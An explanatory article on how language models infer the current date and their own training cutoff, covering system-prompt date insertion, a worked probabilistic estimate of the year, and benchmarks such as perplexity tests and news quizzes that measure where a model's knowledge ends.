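# How language models represent uncertainty about the current date and their own training cutoff

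## Training stages, cutoff dates and where a model gets the date

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from a huge collection of writing. The collection stops at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterward. Suppose the collection stops in January, and in November someone asks the model who holds a certain public office. This question is date-dependent, meaning that the correct answer changes with the day on which someone asks it. If the office changed hands in June, nothing in the model records the change. The model also has no clock, so unless someone supplies the date, it cannot tell directly that ten months have passed. It may name the January holder without any warning, name that person but warn that the answer could be out of date, or look up the answer. Its response depends partly on what it assumes the current date is and when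 it assumes its own knowledge ends.

In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio*, for example, a user of Google's Gemini models complained that a voice model confidently named Joe Biden as the current US president after he had left office. The user guessed that the model's knowledge stopped around late 2025, apparently because its version name included the date December 2025. That guess is very unlikely to be right, since Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and almost any political news from the rest of that year would have identified him as president.

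### How a model learns from text

Language models handle text in tokens, pieces of roughly four characters. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, gives the example of "The dog jumped over the", after which a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. With random draws, the same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer is weak evidence of the underlying probabilities. After a phrase like "The current year is", several different years may each have a fair chance of being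 picked.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Most of a model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. The model also picks up some tendency to assume a particular current date, because people writing in 2024 mostly treat 2024 as the present, and a model trained to continue their writing will tend to do the same.

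After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the replies in a much smaller set of example conversations. These examples can include replies to "What is today's date?" or "When does your knowledge end?", so a model's answer to such a question may repeat wording learned at this stage and depend little on the pretraining text. Many developers then train the model on people's ratings of competing replies.

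After that the weights stay fixed. Firebase (2025), Google's service for app developers, compares the finished model to an encyclopedia "printed last year". Newer information has to come from the input. One source is the system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that a developer places before the user's message. Another is web search, in which software sends queries to a search engine and pastes the results into the input. Neither changes the weights. Jozefiak (2026) notes in *How stale is your AI?* that a model that searches the web uses the pages for one answer and starts the next conversation without them. Even with search, the model must still determine whether a question needs a search and which year to put in the query.

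### Four dates that people confuse

The training-data cutoff is the date of the latest text in a model's training data. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. The release date is the day the developer makes the model available, which for GPT-6 Astra was 3 September 2026. The conversation date is the day someone uses the model. A conversation with GPT-6 Astra on 1 December 2026 takes place three months after its release and seven months after its cutoff. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when someone asks where its knowledge ends. The model generates that date like any other text, so it may not match the real cutoff.

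Models are released months after their training cutoff because developers need time to curate the data, train the model in stages and test the result. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* summarises a talk in which a developer of Google's Gemini software kit put the gap at six to twelve months. Jozefiak's table of 20 models, compiled in September 2026, shows a wider spread, with gaps of about thirteen months for Gemini 3.1 Pro, four for GPT-6 Astra and two for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

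Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they usually rely on the published cutoff, which is the date the developer announces. Some developers announce none. Jozefiak found published cutoffs for 10 of the 20 models. The count should be at least 11, because Jozefiak marks the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash as "not established", but Google DeepMind's model card (a short official description), *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives one.

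A published cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model has seen no later text. This matters for tests of forecasting, which are worthless if the model has already read what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers announce the date to warn users about stale answers, not to promise that all later text was excluded. The date may cover only the pretraining text, while human ratings collected afterwards can add slightly newer information. The paper does accept the release date as a limit, because nearly all developers leave a model version's weights unchanged after release. Researchers can also measure a cutoff by testing a model on dated facts and finding the point at which its accuracy drops.

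Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a model's knowledge may have extended past its self-reported cutoff. When asked directly, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowledge of anything from November onward. When the researchers added to the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly stated that Biden had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 15 November. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November. The researchers allow that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

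### Why some developers publish two cutoffs

Anthropic gives two dates for many of its Claude models. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" as the end of the broader range of training text. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but considers its knowledge most reliable only through January 2025.

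A plausible reason for the lag is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. In July 2025 the web had much more text about that January than about the previous week, so a collection that stops in July has little about the last few months. Either date alone would mislead some people. A user who saw only "July" would trust the model too much about events in June, and a researcher who saw only "January" might test its forecasting on events covered in its training data.

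Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the pairs of dates for three later models. The dates for Fable 5.1 come from *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

| Claude model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training-data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
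| Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

In the last two rows, the two dates are the same. For its newest models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic gives a single date, June 2026, in its main comparison and refers readers elsewhere for the separate cutoffs. Anthropic's public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, mixes the two kinds of cutoff. It lists one date per model and describes each as the end of the training data, but the date for Sonnet 4.6, August 2025, is its reliable cutoff, while the date for Haiku 4.5, July 2025, is its training-data cutoff.

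A second date would not solve the problem for Google DeepMind, because the knowledge of one of its models may stop fourteen months earlier in some subjects than in others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) gives that model's cutoff as March 2026, without qualification. The September card for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash gives the same date but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind does not list those domains, so a user cannot tell from the card which date applies to a given question.

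### How a date reaches the model

A model cannot learn from its training text what day it will be when somebody uses it. The date has to come with the input, and a supplied date is one that a developer, a tool or a user puts there. Products differ in whether they give the model a supplied date, which is a separate matter from how that date affects its answers.

Consumer apps commonly write the date into the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps do this at the start of every conversation. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic used a sentence that only stated the current date, which the software filled in. The Fable 5.1 prompt, which Willison quotes, also puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026 and directs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date.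 This wording gives the model both dates, whereas the older wording left it to infer that time had passed since its training. Willison adds that the date sits near the end of the prompt, which makes sense for caching. Providers save computing time by reusing their processing of an unchanged opening, and a changed date prevents reuse of everything after it.

Developers sometimes tell a model about recent events as well as the date. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff contained a sentence naming Trump as president and giving the date of his inauguration, January 2025. The sentence did not cover the many other offices that change hands. Willison explains that an earlier model needed such help because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and so it would deny that he was president. Anthropic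 removed the language with Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff of January 2026 made it unnecessary.

Developers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its reply. Whether the model is given the date varies there. Anthropic states that updates to its published system prompts do not apply to the API, so developers who want Claude to have the date cannot count on the consumer prompt to provide it.

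OpenAI inserts the current date itself. In August 2025, Willison (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025) sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API, and the model returned the correct date. It did so again, in French, when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. A developer extracted the hidden text and posted it on OpenAI's forum under the heading *TO OPENAI*. Its first two lines gave a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and a current date of 15 August 2025. OpenAI later documented the behaviour for a newer model in *Using GPT-5.5*, which advises developers to remove the date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. They should add another date only where the application needs one, such as the user's local date. The two can differ, since at 5 p.m. in Los Angeles in winter it is already the next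 day in UTC. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, does not discuss the date.

OpenAI had earlier also added a sentence about the training cutoff to the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, as a writer speaking for the company confirmed in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. The writer explained that without the sentence, the model lacked information about its cutoff and made more mistakes about the previous year. A model that reports its cutoff may therefore only be repeating a line that the developer put in the prompt, and anyone studying what a model has learned about its own cutoff has to rule that out.

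Automatic date insertion is convenient, but it can conflict with the date a developer needs. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum post from February 2026, a developer describes testing a scheduling agent on search results saved on a single day. The developer instructed four models to treat 6 February as the current date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February. Its stated reason was that OpenAI's message took priority over the developer's instruction. The developer asked for a way to turn off or override the inserted date.

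At least in mid-2025, Google's API did not supply Gemini with the current date. When tanaikech (2025), in *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, asked Gemini for the date from a Python program, the model replied that it had no built-in clock and could give only its knowledge cutoff. Once the program included the current time in the system instruction, Gemini could use the correct date. Google has since suggested wording for such instructions, which Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces for Gemini 3 Flash. The wording tells the model that it is 2026, that its search queries must follow the supplied date, and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year each time, because a prompt with a fixed year of 2026 will be wrong when 2027 begins.

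### What "belief" and "calibration" mean

Saying that a model believes it is 2025 describes what the model tends to output and implies nothing about inner experience. This tendency can show in the probability the model gives to "2025" after "The current year is", in its answer to a direct question, or in its behaviour, such as the year it types into a search query. These signs can disagree. For example, a model could answer "2026" because the system prompt contains that year, but still put 2025 in a search for the latest news.

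A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose that in January a model names the holders of 100 offices with 90 percent confidence in each answer, and 90 of the names are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions. By November, 18 of the 90 correct answers are out of date, and the ten wrong ones are still wrong. The model's weights have not changed, so it gives the same names with the same confidence, but only 72 are now right, and it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. It could become calibrated again without learning any new names by lowering its confidence to 72 percent. To do that, it would need to estimate how long ago its knowledge ended and how often such offices change hands.

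## What a coherent belief about today's date would require

To judge how stale its knowledge is, a model needs to estimate today's date. Without a supplied date, the estimate will often be wrong, which is not in itself a fault. If a model's training text stops in January 2026 and someone uses it in March 2027, "probably late 2026" is a sensible guess, though wrong. "2025" is harder to defend, because that year ended before the training text did. Answering "2026" and then calculating a person's age as if the year were 2024 is also harder to defend. Researchers can detect faults like these, whatever the true date is, by checking whether a model's beliefs about time are consistent with each other.

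### Conditions that researchers can test

A coherent model would meet four conditions:

1. Today is no earlier than the training-data cutoff.
2. Verb tenses, ages and elapsed times agree with the stated year.
3. Knowledge claims become rarer and less confident toward the date at which the model believes its knowledge ends.
4. Trustworthy evidence about the date changes all the beliefs that depend on it together.

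Today's date cannot be earlier than a model's training cutoff, because nobody can train a model on text from the future. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) used a multiple-choice quiz on daily events to estimate where models' knowledge ended, then asked them for today's date. Their answers correlated fairly well with the estimated cutoffs, but models that simply answered with their cutoff dates would also produce a good correlation while ignoring all the time since. Any model below the diagonal line on Shankar's chart gave a date earlier than its estimated cutoff. Shankar had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API gives them the real date.

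A model's small inferences should agree with the year it states. A model that gives the year as 2027 should refer to 2026 in the past tense and place the 2024 Olympics about three years ago. It should also take "in December" to mean the most recent December, as people do. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini often don't read the phrase this way. They answered yes to the question in the title, and also when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The post is based on few systematic tests, and its questions invite the error because the word "still" and the name Obama both point to a particular period. A model might therefore give these answers even with a sound belief about the current year.

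A model can claim to know too much or too little. If it believes its knowledge ends in January 2026, it should be less sure of events from that month than of those from the previous summer, and it should not describe events from April 2026. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where training data ends, notes that some models give a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after their real one, a combination that no single believed cutoff could explain.

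Evidence about the date should change only some of a model's beliefs. If a developer's system prompt says it is March 2027, the model should change the year it states, the tenses it uses and the ages it calculates, and should become less confident about who holds which office. Its belief about its cutoff should not change, because a new date adds no knowledge of the months between the cutoff and that date. How much the model changes its beliefs should also depend on the source, because a date in a system prompt deserves more trust than one in a short story that a user has pasted. In tests with 351 target years, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting changed the stated year to the target 94.6 percent of the time but changed the year implied by tense only 1.7 percent of the time.

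### Estimating the date without a clock

A member of the public can use a model only after its training text has ended and its developer has released it. Today's date is therefore

T = C + L + A

where C is the training-data cutoff, L is the lag from the cutoff to the release, and A is the time since the release. The model can estimate C from what it knows. It cannot observe L or A, but its training text includes plenty about earlier models, how long their developers took to release them and how long people went on using them. Since neither L nor A can be negative, T can never fall before C. The formula does not fit a developer's own tests before release, when A is below zero.

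As an illustration, let C be the end of January 2026. Let L be 2, 3, 5, 5, 8 or 13 months with equal probability, for an average of 6 months. Let A fall anywhere in the 12 months after release with equal probability, also for an average of 6 months. The mean of T is then 12 months after the cutoff, at the end of January 2027.

The chance of each year is the share of the months of use that fall in it. The year 2026 ends 11 months after the cutoff, so with a lag of 2 months, 9 of the 12 months of use fall in 2026. A lag of 3 months leaves 8, each of the two 5-month lags leaves 6, a lag of 8 leaves 3, and a lag of 13 leaves none. The total is 32 of 72 months, or 44 percent. The year 2028 starts 23 months after the cutoff, and only a model with the 13-month lag is still in use by then. Its last 2 months are 3 percent of the total. The other 38 months, or 53 percent, fall in 2027.

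The best single answer is 2027, but it is wrong nearly half the time. Other questions about time have firmer answers under the same assumptions. Someone born on 1 July 1990 is 36 with a probability of 78 percent, 37 with 15 percent and 35 with 7 percent, because their year aged 36, from July 2026 through June 2027, covers the middle of the range. A coherent model that gave the assumed probabilities for the year would give ages in roughly these proportions.

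The example also shows how the model should respond to new evidence. Suppose the user mentions having bought something on 1 January 2027 but doesn't state today's date. That rules out 2026 and leaves 40 of the 72 months, so the chance of 2027 rises to 95 percent and that of 2028 to 5 percent.

### How realistic the lags and the period of use are

The six lags match real models. Jozefiak's table of release dates and cutoffs gives about two months for Claude Opus 5, three for Claude Haiku 4.5, five each for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and thirteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's Llama 4 has a cutoff of August 2024 and came out on 5 April 2025, so its lag is seven or eight months, depending on whether the cutoff is the end or the start of August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* confirms the cutoffs for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For Haiku 4.5 it lists only the reliable cutoff, February 2025, which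 makes the lag nearly eight months.

Lags also differ by developer. Anthropic's four newest models all have a June 2026 cutoff. Their earliest retirement dates, which Anthropic sets a year after release, imply lags of roughly three to four months. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and a latest update ten months later, in November 2025. A model that knows which company made it could therefore narrow its estimate. In the example, a lag of exactly 3 months would raise the chance of 2026 from 44 to 67 percent, and a lag of exactly 13 months would reduce it to zero.

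One real model has the cutoff used in the example. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic trained the model on data through January 2026, released it on 9 June 2026 and will not retire it before 9 June 2027. If its use were spread evenly over that year, about 56 percent would fall in 2026.

Published cutoffs can be misleading. Anthropic's cutoff for Opus 5 is May 2026, but Shankar found that it seemed to have no more knowledge than models with a January 2026 cutoff, even about software package versions. Its lag is about six months if counted from January, instead of two. In the example, that change alone lowers the chance that the year is 2026 to 39 percent.

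The assumed 12 months of use is somewhat short. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show that the models the company retired in the past two years had been available for about 12 months (Claude Opus 4.1) to 25 months (Claude Haiku 3). OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, after 16 months, and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini in January 2027, after 30 months. Google Cloud guarantees in *Model versions* that Gemini 2.5 Pro will be available for 16 months.

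However, availability is a poor measure of use, because many people switch when a newer model comes out. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. But developers whose software calls a particular version through the API may well keep using it until the shutdown.

The next table keeps the same cutoff and lags and changes only the pattern of use. "Declining" means use falls in a straight line from a peak at release to zero at the end of the period.

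| Use after release | Mean date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 12 months | End of January 2027 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Declining over 12 months | End of November 2026 | 63% | 37% | Under 1% |
| Even over 24 months | End of July 2027 | 22% | 49% | 29% |
| Declining over 24 months | End of March 2027 | 38% | 51% | 11% |

If use is heavier early on, 2026 becomes the best answer, and if the model stays in service longer, 2028 becomes a serious possibility. Since all four patterns are plausible, a model with this cutoff could reasonably name either 2026 or 2027, but not with certainty.

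### Why a model may place its cutoff too early

So far the example has taken C as known, but a model has to infer C unless the developer supplies it. Any error in C moves T by the same amount.

A model is likely to place its training cutoff too early, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that they write 100 articles in the month of an event and 10 in every month after that. When the training text stops, it holds 100 articles about an event from the final month, 220 about a similar event a year earlier and 700 about one five years earlier. The last months before the cutoff therefore have less coverage than earlier periods, and a model can mistake this drop for the end of its knowledge.

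Several observations fit this argument. Models' scores on Shankar's quiz decline gradually near the cutoff instead of dropping at once. Shankar attributes this partly to the undersampling of recent events in training and partly to models' ability to guess some events just after the cutoff. Anthropic gives Haiku 4.5 a reliable cutoff five months earlier than its training-data cutoff. The most direct evidence comes from OLMo 2, whose training text anyone can examine. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year followed the word "In" in samples from its two stages of pretraining. The most frequent years were 2008 and 2010, although the model's cutoff is December 2023. These counts are a rough measure, since a text can mention 2008 without discussing any event from that year, but they leave little doubt that the final years do not dominate the text.

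Old pages cause a related problem. *Knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, explains that even a recent web crawl can include outdated pages. A page last edited in 2021 may still name that year's officeholders in the present tense, and a model has to infer that the page is old.

The bias probably varies between models. The web has been growing, so more writing exists from recent years than from earlier ones, which offsets some of the thinning. A developer can also deliberately choose newer text or teach the model its cutoff during fine-tuning. Anthropic's reliable and training-data cutoffs are the same for Opus 4.7 and later models, and Shankar speculates that a new technique after pretraining may be the reason.

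If the model in the example placed its cutoff only five months early, at the end of August 2025, its best answer would change from 2027 to 2026, even if it reasoned correctly from there. It would give 2026 a 75 percent chance, 2027 a 21 percent chance and 2025 a 4 percent chance, although its own training text rules out 2025. A model that accounted for the effect would set C some months after the point where its knowledge starts to thin.

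### A guess, a refusal and the cutoff year

If a user asks what year it is, the model in the example could answer that it is probably 2027, that 2026 is almost as likely, and that the user should check a calendar. This answer gives a best guess, states its uncertainty, and uses all the evidence the model has.

The model could instead refuse to answer because it has no clock. But it can still narrow down the year, which on the example's assumptions cannot be 2025 or 2029. Refusing is also hard to keep up. If the user next asks for the latest news, the model has to choose a year for the search query, and a user who gives a date of birth and asks for their age will expect a number.

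The model could also answer "2026" because its knowledge ends in that year. This amounts to setting L and A to zero, as if the developer had released the model on the last day of its training text and someone had used it immediately. In the example, the answer would be right 44 percent of the time, but only because a January cutoff leaves most of the year remaining. With a cutoff at the end of October and the same lags, it would never be right, since even the shortest lag puts the release at the end of December.

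If a model gives only a single year, such as "2026", a researcher cannot easily tell whether it is a careful estimate of the current year or a repetition of the training cutoff. The researcher would learn more by asking the model for a probability for each year.

### What models say when asked to reason about the date

There are anecdotes of models reasoning explicitly about the date, but they often come from a single run, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

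Opper's *what year is it ?*, a poll from March 2026, gave ten models a choice of years from 2024 to 2027. Five chose 2024, two chose 2025 and three chose 2026. OpenAI's o3 pointed to a date in its input, and Sonar Reasoning Pro relied on search results. Llama 4 Scout based its answer of 2024 on its knowledge cutoff. DeepSeek V3.2 preferred 2024 partly because it was the earliest option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the formula. It put the end of its training data in early 2025, allowed for the usual time between training and use, and chose 2025. But Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and August 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge, so the model's starting point was too early by more than the time it added.

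Two months later, Opper's *What year is it today?* had six models discuss the same question without fixed options. GPT-5.5 answered 2026, citing a supplied date of 15 May. GLM 5.1 answered 2024 based on its cutoff, and Kimi K2.6 declined to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned that its knowledge extended into 2025 and that models usually stay in use for a year or more after their cutoff. It settled on 2025, although those premises support 2026 at least as strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro insisted that its system environment showed 2024, but a model with a cutoff of January 2025 cannot be running in 2024.

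Models do better when the input contains clues. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (May 2026), sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world since their cutoff and to list what they could infer from it. ("Anthropically" here means reasoning from one's own position as an observer.) GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both found the date, 9 May 2026, in their prompts. Opus 4.7 was highly confident that the prompt gave this date but somewhat less confident that the date was real, since a test could use a made-up one. It also inferred that it had been released after its cutoff, because it knew of no Opus 4.7 from its training. When sphelps gave Opus 4.7 the same request in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, it drew on the computer's files and software instead, and gave highest priority to confirming that version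 7.0 of the Linux kernel had been released. Opus 4.7's two lists of inferences hardly overlapped, although the weights were the same.

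## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

In Opper's poll, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong year mainly because it placed its cutoff too early. To catch such an error, researchers need an estimate of the cutoff that doesn't rely on what the model or its developer says. They can get one from the probabilities the model gives to dated text, or from its answers to questions about dated events.

### Perplexity over dated versions of a page

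*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a text source that a model's predictions fit best. A model has a separate effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia or a country's tax code. Someone who wants tax advice needs to know the model's effective cutoff for the tax code, which may be 2022 even if the developer announces a cutoff of 2023.

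The test uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Text that closely resembles what the model read in training gets a lower perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of values in each month, and averaged the rest. Raw perplexities are not comparable across models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They repeated the test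 on *New York Times* articles, using a different set of 500 articles for each month up to July 2020.

The method gave the right answer for three older model families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Their training data, a public collection called the Pile, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and perplexity dropped noticeably around that month. On the news articles, perplexity rose from early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. Smaller models gave noisier curves but the same date.

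The result for RedPajama was very different. Its training data includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. To find out why, the researchers searched the training text for copies of the same pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80 percent of the copies were from before 2023.

Much of the old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A 2023 snapshot contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

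Developers' filters for repeated text miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate over many snapshots, while the newest may appear only once. Better filtering doesn't necessarily help. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and a version of Pythia trained without those repeats had a less sharp minimum and an earlier effective cutoff. Developers can evidently move the effective cutoff by choosing which text to repeat.

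Perplexity tests need the model's token probabilities, which mostly limits them to models with public weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for instance, used the published code to test five more such models. The point of lowest perplexity shows which version of a page dominates the training text, and that version may be much older than the newest fact the model has learned. RedPajama may well have learned facts from its 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so its 2019 result is better evidence that it will give outdated answers than that its knowledge stops in 2019.

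### Scoring answers to news questions

*LLMLagBench* can test any model that answers questions, including commercial ones. Its researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They accepted questions such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

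The model under test must answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, these scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

The researchers then put the scores in date order and run a change-point algorithm, which splits the series into segments. It looks for the split that minimises

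(spread of scores around each segment's average) + (penalty × number of boundaries)

The penalty stops the algorithm from adding a boundary for every small fluctuation. A boundary where the average drops is a possible measured cutoff.

xAI's Grok-4 has a sharp boundary. It averaged 1.67 points on events up to mid-November 2024. On *LLMLagBench*'s public leaderboard, its monthly score falls from 1.71 in October to 1.00 in December, 0.23 in January 2025 and zero in February. This fits xAI's published cutoff of November 2024. The algorithm actually places two boundaries there, six weeks apart, because it assumes sudden steps and has to represent even a short slope as a staircase. Two boundaries close together are therefore weak evidence of two separate cutoffs.

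Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has boundaries almost two years apart, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first and to 0.05 at the second. The later boundary is close to the January 2025 cutoff that *LLMLagBench* lists for the model. A user who relied only on the listed cutoff would not expect the model to know less about the two years before it.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a single boundary in September 2023, ten months before the published cutoff of July 2024 that *LLMLagBench* lists. But the model does poorly even before the boundary, averaging 0.72, and its average falls to 0.19 afterward. It averages 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025, so it may have learned a little about 2024, though lucky guesses could also explain such low scores. The test shows that the model is unreliable on events after September 2023, but it can't establish that OpenAI's training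 text stopped there.

### How a refusal can look like ignorance

An "I don't know" answer gets zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and a model may decline even when its training data covers the event. Its score would then fall at the date where it starts refusing, which may be earlier than where its knowledge ends.

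*LLMLagBench* therefore also counts refusals. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5 to 77 percent across its boundary, and Sonnet 4's reached 95 percent. Grok-4's scores fell as its refusals rose, which the researchers take as a sign that it begins refusing close to the true end of its data. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the model were refusing questions it could answer.

GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November, and it refused 99 percent of questions after the boundary. But it correctly described a meeting from November 2023 after Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in its system prompt, so at least part of the sudden drop may come from trained refusal.

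Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is another doubtful case. Its published cutoff is January 2025, but it scored 0.57 for June 2024 and zero for July, with refusals at 99 percent. When asked, it gives July 2024 as its cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro has the same published cutoff but scored 1.57 for November 2024. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether Flash learned much less about late 2024 or refused to answer from what it had learned.

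Sometimes refusals do reflect ignorance. One of Mistral's smaller models refused to answer almost every question about 2025, and all 15 answers it gave were wrong.

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has newer knowledge. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, found that many models that knew about the reform still gave the old place names by default. A question that didn't mention the reform would class most of these models as outdated, while one that did would make them seem more up to date than they are in ordinary use. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) scores what models know separately from what they say they know.

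### Tests that force a choice

Multiple-choice tests avoid refusals by requiring an answer. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese about China and half in English about the United States. They cover the economy and public policy, industries, market-wide movements, and individual assets such as shares. In one question, the model must pick the day in August 2024 when the S&P 500 closed at its lowest. The researchers date each question by when the fact became public, since a July inflation figure usually comes out in August.

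Each model answers every question three times. The researchers first test whether accuracy really declines over the months, and whether it was above the 25 percent expected from guessing before the decline. They then fit a curve with a high level, a straight decline and a low level:

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S), for months t from S to B

S is the last month at the high level, and B, the first month at the low level, is reported as the measured cutoff. Repeating the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions shows how much B depends on the particular questions used.

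Accuracy could also fall because later questions are harder. Li and colleagues checked for this with older Qwen2.5 models, which were released before any of the months compared. Between the first four months and the last four, accuracy fell by 46.8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.3 points for the older models, so question difficulty explains little of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop.

They also checked the dates by asking models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87 percent of the time for results published before its decline began and 31 percent of the time for those published after it ended. An older model's accuracy fell from 13 to 4 percent. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and for Qwen3.8, recall fell only slightly more than in the older model, and the difference could be due to chance. The boundary seems to apply to some other financial questions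 for some models, but researchers shouldn't assume it does for all of them.

Forcing a choice can change the result enormously. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8 percent right when it had to choose. When it could also answer "IDK" (I don't know), it did so 96.4 percent of the time, and its score fell to 3.5 percent. Of the few questions it did answer, it got 98.4 percent right. Suppose that in the forced test it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance. Then

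k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.538

so k is about 38 percent, roughly eleven times the share it answered correctly when it could abstain. This is a rough estimate, because a model can sometimes rule out an option without knowing the answer. But a test that allowed abstention and scored it as ignorance would miss most of what the model knew.

Shankar's quiz also forces a choice, with eight options per question, so guessing gives 12.5 percent. The questions are about what happened on a given day and come from Wikipedia's lists of daily events, such as its page on 2025 in the United States. Shankar plots the error rate over time and takes the midpoint of the rise as the cutoff. For GPT-5.4, this estimate agrees with OpenAI's published date. The method works less well for models that make many errors on all dates. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Shankar ran at a low reasoning setting, appeared to have knowledge of the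 future because its errors were so frequent before the cutoff.

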